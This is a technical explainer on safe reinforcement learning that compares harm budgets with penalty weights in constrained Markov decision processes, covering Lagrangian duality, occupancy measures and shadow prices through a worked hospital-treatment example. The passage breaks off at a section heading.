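# Penalty weights and harm budgets in safe reinforcement learning, and when they give the same policy

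## Capping expected harm and charging for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the decisions to do little harm. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) says the applications where this requirement is crucial include autonomous driving, robotics, healthcare and large language models.

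A designer can build the demand to limit harm into the problem in two ways. One is to set a ceiling on expected harm and find the most beneficial behaviour within it. The other is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of harm from the benefit and maximise the result. These correspond to a quota and a tax in economics. In some cases a well-chosen penalty leads to the same behaviour as the ceiling, but in others no penalty does.

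The difference between a cap and a penalty bears on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) examines that claim for problems with caps. If a penalty could always replace the cap, a single number would be enough, because the designer could subtract the penalty from the reward.

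### States, actions and policies

The usual model for a series of decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, when a doctor adjusts a drug dose every hour, the patient's condition at a given hour is the state and the dose is the action. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible condition an hour later. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present condition and dose, not on earlier ones. In an ordinary MDP, each step also produces one number, the reward, which records how good the outcome was. In the problems here, each step produces an outcome signal y, which measures benefit, and a harm signal h.

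A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, such as 0.3 for the high dose and 0.7 for the low dose.

With a single reward, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Under a cap on expected harm, the best policy may need to randomize and may depend on the starting state, as a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows. From the left state the agent can stay or move right, and from the right state it can only stay. Each action earns a main score and a second score. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, staying on the right earns 1 on both, and moving from left to right earns 1 on the main score but −1 on the second. The example counts only one step and requires the second score to average at least zero.

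Suppose the process starts on the left with probability 0.8. Always moving brings the other score to −0.6, which breaks the requirement, while never moving satisfies it and gives a main score of 0.2. Moving with probability 1/4 brings the other score to zero and the main score to 0.4, twice the main score of the permitted deterministic policy. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best probability of moving rises to 2/3. So the best policy under a ceiling may have to randomise, and it depends on where the process is likely to start. But it doesn't need memory of past states, because every policy that uses the full history has a memoryless equivalent with the same scores.

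To compare policies over many steps, we add up each signal and let later steps count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less. The benefit of a policy π is

J_Y(π) = E[ y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything chance might do while the policy is in force. The expected harm is the same sum for the other signal:

J_H(π) = E[ h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + … ]

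With γ = 0.9, a harm ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a harm now, and a harm of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Discounted harm therefore doesn't equal the number of harms unless they all happen in the first step. Some researchers instead use the undiscounted total over an episode of fixed length, or the long-run average per step, which Yu and colleagues study.

### Three groups of patients

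In a small example, a hospital must decide which of sixty patients, in three groups of twenty, get a new treatment. The state is the patient's group, and the action is to treat or not. Each patient requires only one decision, so the discount factor has no effect, and benefit and harm are totals over the sixty patients. Treating all of group A adds 40 units of benefit and harms 4 patients on average. Treating group B adds 24 units and harms 6, and treating group C adds 4 units and harms 2. Withholding treatment adds no benefit and harms nobody.

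The hospital can treat or not treat each of three groups, so it has eight deterministic policies. The last column of the table gives the highest benefit that any policy, deterministic or stochastic, can reach at the same expected harm.

| Groups treated | Expected harm | Benefit | Highest benefit at that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| A | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 24 | 48 |
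| A and C | 6 | 44 | 48 |
| B and C | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| A and B | 10 | 64 | 64 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 68 | 68 |

Plotting the last column with harm on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical axis gives the trade-off curve, which runs in straight lines through (0, 0), (4, 40), (10, 64) and (12, 68). Treating the groups in order of benefit per patient harmed, which is 10 in group A, 4 in B and 2 in C, gives the most benefit for a given amount of harm. These ratios are also the slopes of the three lines, so the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Group C comes last, even though its patients run the smallest risk of harm (one in ten, against one in five in A and three in ten in B), because its treatment brings them so little benefit.

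Policies on the lines between the corners are randomized. If the hospital treats everyone in group A and treats each patient in group B with probability one half, expected harm is 4 + 3 = 7 and expected benefit is 40 + 12 = 52. The four deterministic policies that are not corners all fall below the curve. Treating A and C comes closest, with 4 units less benefit than a policy that treats all of A and randomizes treatment in B to give the same expected harm.

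### A budget and a price

The capped problem sets a harm budget δ:

maximise J_Y(π) subject to J_H(π) ≤ δ

The penalised problem has no budget. It charges a fixed, non-negative weight β for each unit of harm:

maximise J_Y(π) − βJ_H(π)

The hospital treats only group A, whether it has a budget of 4 or a weight of 5. With the weight, group A is worth 40 − 5 × 4 = 20 after the charge, while B is worth 24 − 5 × 6 = −6 and C is worth 4 − 5 × 2 = −6.

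The budget δ and the weight β are in different units. The budget is an amount of harm, here measured in patients, and the weight is an amount of benefit per unit of harm. A weight therefore has to change with the units of benefit. If every benefit figure doubles, a weight of 5 leads to treating group B as well as group A, since B is now worth 48 − 30 = 18, while a budget of 4 still leads to treating A alone. A budget has to change with the size of the population. If the hospital instead has twice as many patients in each group, a budget of 4 covers only half of group A, while a weight of 5 still leads to treating all of A and none of B.

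People often call the budget a "hard" constraint. It is hard in the sense that no amount of benefit can justify expected harm above δ. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei apply this to trained agents by ranking every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their rewards. If treating group C brought 4,000 units of benefit instead of 4, the hospital under a budget of 4 would treat all of C and only half of A, to keep expected harm at 4. Under a weight of 5, it would treat A and C in full and accept an expected harm of 6.

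The budget is a hard constraint on expected harm, so actual harm can still exceed it. If each of the twenty patients in group A independently runs a one-in-five risk, the policy exactly meets a budget of 4 on average, but more than 4 patients suffer harm in about 37 percent of such groups. Designers who want a stricter limit can cap harm in single episodes, single states or the worst outcomes instead. The budget also does not control who bears the harm. With a budget of 4, all of the expected harm falls on group A.

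Both problems also take the harm signal as given, so someone has to decide what counts as harm. Counterfactual definitions compare a patient's outcome with what another action would have produced for the same patient, and they can give a different count from a tally of bad outcomes. Ray and colleagues discuss the related objection that constraints may only move the difficulty elsewhere, because a mistake in the harm signal can produce an unsafe agent. The objection is fair, but it doesn't favor a weight over a budget, because a weight multiplies the same signal.

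### From queues to robots

An MDP with ceilings on one or more expected sums is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and it is much older than safe reinforcement learning. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, proved that Markov decision problems with a finite number of steps can be written as linear programs, which maximise a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities. They wanted this form because the standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last decision and is poorly suited to problems with many side constraints. In a linear program, each side constraint is just another inequality.

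Much of the later work came from communication networks. In *Optimality results for a simple flow control problem*, Ma and Makowski (1987) considered a queue whose controller must let through as much traffic as possible while keeping the average queue length within a given limit. Decades before anyone trained a neural network under a constraint, they used Lagrangian arguments to solve this capped problem through penalised ones, with an adjustable penalty on queue length. The best strategy was a threshold rule that brought the average queue length up to the limit.

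*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) brought the theory together, and the field still cites it for basic results. Its controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others, typically involving delays, loss probabilities and throughput. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that voice, video and data had come to share a single network, and each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay and loss. This makes the constrained formulation appealing to network engineers. A contract with a customer may specify such bounds, but it is unlikely to set an exchange rate between one caller's delay and another's throughput.

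Safe reinforcement learning adopted the CMDP to limit damage instead of delay. Ray and colleagues call it the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable, and propose it as the main formalism for safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without doing serious harm. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has simulated robots that must reach a goal, press a button or push a box among obstacles. Reward measures progress on the task. A separate cost signal is 1 whenever the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a human chooses the limit on its expected total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the constrained criterion as a prevalent approach, but complain that researchers have formulated many kinds of constraint and done little to work out how they relate. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement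 Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) cites work on medical uses, including sepsis treatment and radiotherapy planning under dose limits.

Ray and colleagues give two main reasons for setting a budget rather than a weight. A designer usually knows what level of safety is acceptable, but cannot work out in advance which weight will achieve it. Too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may produce an agent that learns nothing. This difficulty arises for a robot whose possible behaviours nobody can list, but not in the hospital example, where all the benefits and harms are known and the right weight takes a minute to calculate.

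Their second reason is that a fixed weight, even one that eventually leads to a safe policy, does not ensure safety during training. This is a weaker argument for the capped problem itself because, by their own account, the CMDP framework defines which policies are acceptable and which is best, but not how to stay within the limit while learning.

They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A budget reflects this because it gives no credit for reducing harm below δ, whereas a weight rewards every reduction down to zero. That seems right for a robot that has to keep a certain distance from a wall, but it is much less convincing for the hospital, where sparing the fourth patient matters as much as sparing the fifth.

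### What "the same policy" can mean

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning often call a capped problem and a problem with a price "equivalent", and the word needs care. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, follow common practice when they replace the capped problem with what they call an equivalent one. In the notation used here it is:

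maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of J_Y(π) − λ(J_H(π) − δ)

Here λ is a multiplier, a penalty weight that can change until the policy meets the budget. The replacement is sound because minimizing over λ excludes only policies that are over budget. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and equals the policy's benefit. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers the expression without limit, so that policy cannot be the maximum.

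Andam and colleagues then treat training with a fixed weight as the special case in which the multiplier λ never changes. This is also accurate, but the equivalence does not carry over to this case. Once λ is fixed, λδ is a constant that affects no decision, so the problem reduces to the penalised one, in which a policy that exceeds the budget incurs a finite penalty and may well still score highest.

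"The same policy" could mean three things. The weakest is that the solutions of the two problems have the same expected benefit and harm, so they sit at the same point on the trade-off curve. (Strong duality, the result researchers most often invoke here, equates only the best capped value with the lowest upper bound obtained from penalised problems.) Quite different policies can share a point. Suppose the hospital treats group A and wants to treat half of group B on average. It can toss a coin for each patient in B, or toss one coin for the whole group. With separate coins, the number of B patients treated will usually be near ten, while with a single coin it is always twenty or none. A hospital manager would hardly regard these as the same policy, but both have an expected benefit J_Y of 52 and an expected harm J_H of 7.

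A stricter meaning is that the two problems have the same set of optimal policies. This is true of a budget of 4 and a weight of 5, because treating group A alone is the only solution to both. It is not true of a budget of 7 and a weight of 4. With a budget of 7, the only solution is to treat A and give each patient in B an even chance of treatment. At a weight of 4, group A is worth 40 − 16 = 24, group B is worth 24 − 24 = 0 and group C is worth −4, so a policy that treats A and leaves out C scores 24 whatever fraction of B it treats. The solution to the budget problem is therefore one of infinitely many solutions to the weighted problem, and their expected harm ranges from 4 to 10.

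Under the third, practical meaning, a solver returns the same policy for both problems. A solver is an algorithm that outputs one solution to a problem, even when there are many. Given the weight of 4, it might output the policy with an expected harm of 7 or the one with 10, because the penalised objective scores them equally. Two solvers can also return different policies when the two problems have the same set of optimal policies, if that set has more than one member, and they can return the same policy by chance when the sets differ. The three meanings coincide for every solver that finds an exact optimum only when both problems have the same single solution.

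## When a penalty weight and a harm budget match

In the hospital example, a budget of 4 and a weight of 5 both lead to treating group A alone. Every weight has a matching budget, because a policy that is best at a fixed weight is also best under a budget equal to the harm it causes. The proof is short and needs almost no assumptions. Finding a weight to match a given budget is harder, because it depends on the trade-off curve never getting steeper as harm increases. In a CMDP, randomisation gives the curve this shape.

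### From a weight to a budget

Hugh Everett, the physicist better known for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, published the easier direction in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). Let π_β be a policy that maximises J_Y − βJ_H, and let δ_β be its expected harm. No policy π scores higher than π_β, so

J_Y(π) − βJ_H(π) ≤ J_Y(π_β) − βδ_β

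and moving the harm terms to the right gives

J_Y(π) ≤ J_Y(π_β) − β(δ_β − J_H(π))

If the harm of π is at most δ_β, the bracket is zero or positive, so the benefit of π is no greater than that of π_β. Therefore π_β solves the capped problem with δ set to δ_β.

Suppose β is positive and a policy π also solves the capped problem at δ_β. Then π brings as much benefit as π_β, so by the same inequality β(δ_β − J_H(π)) must be zero, and π must cause exactly δ_β of harm. It then has the same penalised score as π_β, so it is a penalised maximiser too. The solutions of the capped problem at δ_β are therefore exactly the penalised maximisers whose harm is δ_β.

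This can fail when the weight is zero. Suppose a fourth group, D, gains nothing from the treatment, which harms one of its patients on average. With no penalty for harm, treating all four groups ties with treating only A, B and C, at 68 units of benefit. Treating all four causes 13 units of harm, but a budget of 13 also permits treating only A, B and C, which causes 12. Any weight between 0 and 2 rules out treating D while keeping the other three groups.

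The proof doesn't use states, discounting or probabilities. Everett stated the method for any real-valued objective on any set, with any finite number of limits, so it also holds for deterministic policies, neural networks and long-run averages. He called it "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true one, but acknowledged that it won't always find one. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, a letter published two years later, objected to the label. It describes simple problems with a nonconvex objective where each penalised problem can be solved immediately, but reports no way to combine those solutions into even a reasonable approximation to the solution of the capped problem. Both are right, because the method gives a correct answer for whatever budget the policy happens to use up, but that may never be the budget anyone wanted.

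Trained policies rarely maximise the penalised score exactly, but Everett also had a result for approximate maximisers. If a policy's penalised score is within ε of the highest possible, its benefit is within ε of the best for a budget equal to its own harm. The proof is the one above with ε added to the right-hand side. For example, at a weight of 5, treating A and C scores 44 − 30 = 14, which is 6 below the best score of 20. This policy causes 6 units of harm, and the highest benefit at that harm is 48, so its benefit of 44 falls short by 4, which is within the bound of 6. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses Everett's result for approximate maximisers to divide a budget among data samples.

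However, a small ε doesn't mean that the harm is close to the exact maximiser's. At a weight of 4.1, treating A alone scores 23.6 and treating A and B scores 23. A solver that is off by 0.6 could return the second policy, which harms 10 patients, instead of the first, which harms 4. Each is the best policy for its own level of harm, but a hospital that chose the weight to keep harm at 4 would exceed its limit by 6 patients.

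### Why the reverse needs randomisation

Usually the designer knows the harm budget and needs to find the penalty weight. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, describe the procedure implicit in Everett's paper, which is to guess a weight, find its best policy, compare the policy's harm with the budget, and guess again. If the harm equals the budget, the policy solves the capped problem. They add that when the weight is zero, the policy also solves it if the harm is below the budget.

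A policy and a weight that meet these conditions form a "saddle point" of the expression J_Y(π) − λ(J_H(π) − δ). No other policy raises the expression at that weight, and no other weight lowers it for that policy. Border, in *Constrained maxima and saddlepoints*, proves that a saddle point gives a solution of the capped problem for any functions on any set.

But Brooks and Geoffrion warn that many practical problems have no saddle point. The plot of benefit against harm shows why. Policies with the same penalised score at weight β lie on a straight line of slope β, and a higher score means a higher line. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves up. Treating A and C, at 6 units of harm and 44 of benefit, lies below the line from A alone to A and B, so a rising line always touches one of those two after it touches A and C. If the hospital had to use a deterministic policy,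 no weight would lead it to treat A and C.

Randomising between options makes the points below that line achievable. Brooks and Geoffrion show that a problem with finitely many options becomes a linear program once the decision-maker can choose a probability for each option. They argue that if randomised choices are acceptable, the problem should have been written that way from the start.

When a problem involves decisions over many steps, the simplest way to randomise is to toss a coin before the first step and follow one policy throughout if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. The expected benefit and expected harm are then the averages of the two policies' values. If one policy is optimal for a harm budget of 4 and the other for a budget of 10, the coin toss meets a budget of 7 and has an expected benefit equal to the average of theirs. The best policy for a budget of 7 must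 do at least as well, so the trade-off curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never passes above it. *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Luo, Li and Pappas, 2025) uses this argument for a sensor that has to balance the accuracy of a receiver's estimates against how often it transmits.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

An agent that uses the coin has to remember how it landed. Occupancy measures show how to find a memoryless policy that does the same job. The occupancy measure of a policy π records how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later visits counting for less:

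d_π(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

With γ = 0.9 the entries add up to 10 under every policy. Some researchers multiply them all by 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1. If y(s, a) and h(s, a) are the average outcome and harm when the agent takes action a in state s, then

J_Y(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) y(s, a)

J_H(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) h(s, a)

where the sums run over all pairs of a state and an action. This works like an invoice, with each visit frequency as a quantity and y or h as the unit price. The prices don't depend on the policy, so both totals are linear in the quantities.

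A table of numbers has to balance to be the occupancy measure of some policy. For every state, the discounted visits must equal the discounted arrivals:

Σ_a d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of arriving there after action a′ in state s′. When there are finitely many states and actions, every non-negative table that satisfies these equations belongs to a memoryless policy. To recover that policy, divide each entry d(s, a) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of taking action a there. (In a state the process never visits, any action will do.)

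The capped problem is then to choose nonnegative entries of d that maximise Σ d(s, a) y(s, a), subject to the balance equations and Σ d(s, a) h(s, a) ≤ δ. The objective and constraints are all linear in d, so this is a linear program. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) call this equivalence between a CMDP and a linear program well known and credit it to Altman.

The problem looks much worse when written in terms of the action probabilities themselves, because benefit isn't concave in them. Suppose a treatment takes two injections one step apart and brings 10 units of benefit with the second. A policy gives the first injection with probability p, and gives the second with probability q to patients who have had the first. With γ = 0.9, the benefit is 9pq, so always injecting gives 9 and never injecting gives 0. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives p = q = 1/2 and a benefit of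 only 2.25, half of what the coin gives.

Averaging the two occupancy measures avoids the loss. The policy that never injects never reaches the decision about the second injection, so it adds nothing to that part of the table. Dividing the averaged entries gives p = 1/2 and q = 1, so half of the patients start the treatment and all of those who start it finish. This policy earns 4.5, the same as choosing between the two policies by coin flip, but it doesn't require remembering the result of the flip.

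Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, use another small example to prove that the benefit may not be concave in the policy's parameters, and that the set of parameters satisfying the constraint may not be convex. This causes difficulties for algorithms that adjust the parameters step by step. It doesn't affect the relation between budgets and weights, which depends only on which pairs of benefit and harm are attainable.

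### Strong duality

Each penalised problem gives an upper limit on what the capped problem can achieve. For a weight λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of J_Y(π) − λ(J_H(π) − δ) over all policies, which is the best penalised score plus λδ. A policy within budget has J_H(π) − δ at or below zero, so its benefit can't exceed D(λ). For the hospital with a budget of 7, the limits are:

| Weight λ | Best penalised score | 7λ | Upper limit D(λ) |
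|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| 2 | 44 | 14 | 58 |
| 3 | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| 5 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The lowest limit is 24 + 28 = 52, at λ* = 4, and the best policy within the budget also brings 52 units of benefit. Strong duality means that these two numbers are equal. Without it, the lowest limit would be higher than the benefit of the best policy within the budget, and the difference between the two would be the duality gap. A gap can occur when the designer restricts the policies, for example to deterministic ones.

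Altman's book contains the result for finite problems. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove it for continuous states and actions, provided that the reward functions are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. The requirement that such a strictly feasible policy exists is called Slater's condition. In this proof, policies may use any probability distribution over actions.

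Their proof follows the route above. They express benefit and harm through occupancy measures, which form a convex set, so any average of two is the measure of some policy. The best attainable benefit is therefore a concave function of the constraint levels. They set it to minus infinity at levels no policy can meet, which keeps the function concave. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, there is no gap when the function is concave and some policy is strictly feasible.

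Paternain and colleagues conclude that the two problems are "equivalent" and that weights and constraint levels trace out the same trade-off curve. As a statement about values, this is right. What it implies for policies takes one more step. Let π* solve the capped problem, and suppose that some finite weight λ* attains the lowest limit. Then

J_Y(π*) ≤ J_Y(π*) − λ*(J_H(π*) − δ) ≤ D(λ*) = J_Y(π*)

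The left inequality holds because π* is within budget, and the middle one because D(λ*) is the highest score any policy can get. Since the chain starts and ends with the same number, all its terms are equal. So π* is optimal for the penalised problem at λ*, and λ*(J_H(π*) − δ) is zero, so either the weight is zero or the policy uses the whole budget. Therefore, if strong duality holds for a budget with a finite λ*, the best policy within that budget is also optimal under the penalty weight λ*, although other policies may tie with it.

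### What a strictly feasible policy adds

The word "finite" matters in that argument. Suppose a doctor can choose any dose x from 0 to 1, with benefit √x and harm x, and the harm budget is zero, so the only permitted dose is 0. At a weight λ of at least 1/2, the best dose is 1/(4λ²), which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches 0. The upper limit D(λ) is 1/(4λ), which approaches the capped value of 0 as λ grows, so there is no duality gap. But no finite weight selects the permitted dose, because the trade-off curve is infinitely steep at zero harm.

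No dose is strictly feasible here, because the budget is zero and harm can't be negative. With any positive budget, a dose of 0 would keep harm below the budget, so a finite penalty weight would match that budget.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the trade-off curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, each with a finite slope. A linear program that has a solution also has a finite optimal multiplier, so one exists here whenever some policy meets the budget. If the hospital's budget is zero, it has no strictly feasible policy either, but any weight above 10 leads it to treat nobody. This case matters because "cause no harm" is a natural requirement, and it can never satisfy Slater's condition when the harm signal is non-negative.

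Slater's condition is still useful in finite problems because it limits how large λ* can be. Suppose a policy π̄ stays below the budget by a margin of at least ξ. At weight λ* its score is at least J_Y(π̄) + λ*ξ, and this can't exceed the best capped benefit J_Y(π*). So, as Ding and colleagues show,

λ* ≤ (J_Y(π*) − J_Y(π̄)) / ξ

With a budget of 7, treating nobody leaves a margin of 7 and gives a limit of 52/7, or about 7.4. Treating A alone leaves a margin of 3 and gives (52 − 40)/3 = 4, which is exactly λ*. A policy close to the budget can still give a tight limit if it performs well for the harm it causes. Algorithms that search for the multiplier use a limit of this kind to set their search range.

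### Long-run averages and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 extend strong duality to harder settings. Yu and colleagues replace discounted sums with long-run averages per step. They assume that the problem is "weakly communicating", which means roughly that some policy keeps moving among all the states except those that every policy eventually leaves for good. The visit frequencies that memoryless policies can reach may then not form a convex set, so the capped problem is no longer a linear program. The set is like a polygon that is missing some of its edge points but still has all its corners and its whole interior. Yu and colleagues prove that the corners and interior are enough for strong duality if there are finitely many states and actions and the budget is feasible. They need Slater's condition only to bound λ*. It remains unclear whether the result holds when a problem can have several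 separate groups of states that the process never leaves.

Because of the missing points, the values can match even when the capped problem has no best policy. Suppose a machine starts out running and earns 1 unit of benefit and 1 of harm at each step it runs. It earns neither when it idles, and each switch between running and idling takes a step that causes 1 unit of harm and no benefit. If the average harm may not exceed 1/2, the machine should run half of the time. But a memoryless policy can only do that by switching repeatedly, which uses up some of the harm budget. It can bring the average benefit as close to 1/2 as one likes by switching more rarely, but it can't reach 1/2. At a penalty weight of 1, the best penalised score is 0, and adding 1 × 1/2 gives an upper bound of 1/2 on the average benefit. Since memoryless policies can get arbitrarily close to this bound, there is no duality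 gap, even though none of them reaches it.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that can't see the state, such as a robot that has only noisy camera images. The best policy may then depend on everything the agent has seen and done. Zaccaria and colleagues keep only the last few observations and actions, and treat each window of them as a state of an ordinary CMDP. Strong duality holds exactly in that simplified model, and λ* has a known bound.

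The match is approximate for the real problem. If each new observation multiplies the effect of old information on the agent's beliefs by at most 1 − κ, and rewards and costs per step are between 0 and 1, then benefit and harm in the model differ from the real ones by at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)², where l is the window length. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a window of 5 gives a limit of 6.25, which is nearly useless because the totals can't exceed 10, but a window of 10 gives a limit of about 0.2. Lowering the model's budget by this limit ensures that any policy that meets the lowered budget in the model also meets the real budget.

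### The multiplier as a slope

Let v(δ) be the best benefit under a budget of δ. At the weight λ* for this budget, no policy scores above D(λ*) = v(δ). So for any policy π that meets some other budget δ′,

J_Y(π) ≤ v(δ) + λ*(J_H(π) − δ) ≤ v(δ) + λ*(δ′ − δ)

This also holds for the best policy at δ′, so a straight line of slope λ* through the point for δ lies on or above the trade-off curve everywhere. Where the curve has a single slope, λ* equals that slope. The multiplier is then the benefit gained per extra unit of budget, which economists call a shadow price. *Mathematical methods for economic theory* derives this with calculus for smooth problems, but the inequality above also covers curves with corners.

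For the hospital, budgets and weights correspond as follows:

| Budget δ | Best benefit | Weights that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 or more |
| Between 0 and 4 | 10δ | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 to 10 |
| Between 4 and 10 | 24 + 4δ | 4 |
| 10 | 64 | 2 to 4 |
| Between 10 and 12 | 44 + 2δ | 2 |
| 12 | 68 | 0 to 2 |
| Above 12 | 68 | 0 |

At a budget of 7, one more unit of budget raises the best benefit from 52 to 56, and one unit less lowers it to 48. Both changes are 4, so only a weight of 4 matches. At a budget of 4, one more unit raises the best benefit by 4 and one unit less lowers it by 10, so any weight from 4 to 10 matches. When the weight is strictly between 4 and 10, the penalty problem and the budget problem have the same set of optimal policies. The same is true for a budget of 10 and a weight strictly between 2 and 4.

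This slope is different from the average benefit per unit of harm, which at a budget of 7 is 52/7, or about 7.4. The average is higher because it includes group A, whose treatment gives more benefit per unit of harm. The multiplier of 4 describes only the last patients to be treated, so it is more useful for judging the budget. A hospital can use it this way without adopting a penalty. If the hospital wouldn't accept one more harmed patient in return for 4 units of benefit, its budget is too high.

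Luo and colleagues prove that the trade-off curve in their sensor problem also consists of straight pieces with deterministic policies at the corners. Because they minimise both estimation error and transmissions, their curve is falling and convex, while the hospital's is rising and concave. The slopes of the pieces are the multipliers at which the best deterministic policy changes. Between two such multipliers the best policy stays the same, so a designer can store the corner policies in a table and look up the right one when the weight changes. For a budget between two corners, the table gives the two policies to mix. Their algorithm, SPLIT, finds the whole curve by solving a number of penalised problems proportional to the number of corners. Approximate methods that try many budgets or weights needed more than ten times as many solutions to come close to that curve.

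With many types of patient, the pieces become short and the corners slight. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) studies the general version of the hospital's decision, in which a policy sets each person's probability of treatment based on their characteristics. For a fixed multiplier, the problem splits into a separate problem for each type of person, and the solution is to treat everyone of that type or no one, unless the two options tie. When the budget is the only binding constraint, λ* is the multiplier at which expected spending equals the budget. If the ratio of benefit to cost varies smoothly across the population, a slightly larger budget means a slightly lower λ*, and the wide ranges in the hospital's table disappear.

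### Budgets that are too large or too small

Beyond a budget of 12, the hospital has nobody left to treat, so the curve is flat and λ* is zero. The best policy under a budget of 15 is the most beneficial policy overall, and it leaves 3 units unused. Luo and colleagues define the smallest sufficient budget as the point beyond which increasing the budget brings no improvement. They point out that designs that start from a fixed budget often use more of it than necessary.

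A budget can also be too tight for any policy to meet. Suppose the illness itself harms 3 of the hospital's patients whatever the doctors do, and the harm signal counts them. Then no policy satisfies a budget of 2, and the capped problem has no solution. The penalised problem still has a solution at every weight. Above a weight of 10, the solution is to treat nobody, which leaves 3 units of harm. D(λ) is then −λ(3 − 2) = −λ, which falls without limit as the weight grows, so no λ* exists. Someone who works only with weights sees a reasonable-looking policy each time and gets no direct warning that the budget can't be met.

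### Checking results at two weights

Published results often give the benefit and harm of policies trained at several weights. A simple test can show that such policies were not all optimal, without any knowledge of the problem behind them. Let π₁ be an exact maximiser at a weight β₁ and π₂ at a larger weight β₂. Each scores at least as high as the other at its own weight:

J_Y(π₁) − β₁J_H(π₁) ≥ J_Y(π₂) − β₁J_H(π₂)

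J_Y(π₂) − β₂J_H(π₂) ≥ J_Y(π₁) − β₂J_H(π₁)

Adding the two inequalities shows that π₂ can't cause more harm than π₁. If it causes less, rearranging them gives

β₁ ≤ (J_Y(π₁) − J_Y(π₂)) / (J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂)) ≤ β₂

So if we divide the benefit lost by moving to the larger weight by the harm avoided, the result must lie between the two weights. The hospital treats A and B at a weight of 3, but only A at a weight of 5. The change loses 24 units of benefit and harms 6 fewer patients, so the ratio is 24/6 = 4, which is between 3 and 5.

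Suppose someone reports that the best policy is to treat all three groups at a weight of 1, and only A and C at a weight of 3. The ratio is (68 − 44)/(12 − 6) = 4, which is above 3, so at least one of these policies can't maximise the score at its weight. Treating A and C fails at a weight of 3, where it scores 26 and treating A and B scores 34.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a policy that isn't optimal can still pass. If the reported policies instead treated A and B at a weight of 3 and A and C at a weight of 6, the ratio would be 20/4 = 5, which is within range, even though treating A alone is better at 6. A failure can also have more than one cause. Training may have stopped short of the optimum, or the reported benefit and harm may differ from the quantities in the objective, for instance because training discounted later steps and the evaluation didn't. If the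 two policies are within ε₁ and ε₂ of their best scores, the ratio can fall below β₁ by up to ε₁ divided by the harm avoided, or exceed β₂ by up to ε₂ divided by the same amount. Even tiny errors can therefore push the ratio out of range when the two policies cause almost the same harm.

The same ratio helps to find λ*, because it is the weight at which the two policies tie. *New Lagrangian dual algorithms for solving the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (2024) uses it to choose the next multiplier to try. For the hospital with a budget of 7, the search can start with treating nobody, which is below the budget, and treating everybody, which is above it. Their ratio is 68/12, about 5.7, and at that weight the best policy is to treat A alone, with a harm of 4. This replaces treating nobody as the policy below the budget. The new ratio is 28/8 = 3.5, and at that weight the best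 policy is to treat A and B, with a harm of 10. This replaces treating everybody as the policy above the budget. The next ratio is 24/6 = 4. At a weight of 4, these two policies tie and no other policy scores higher, so the search stops with λ* = 4 and one tied policy on each side of the budget.

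## Why the right weight may still not return the right policy

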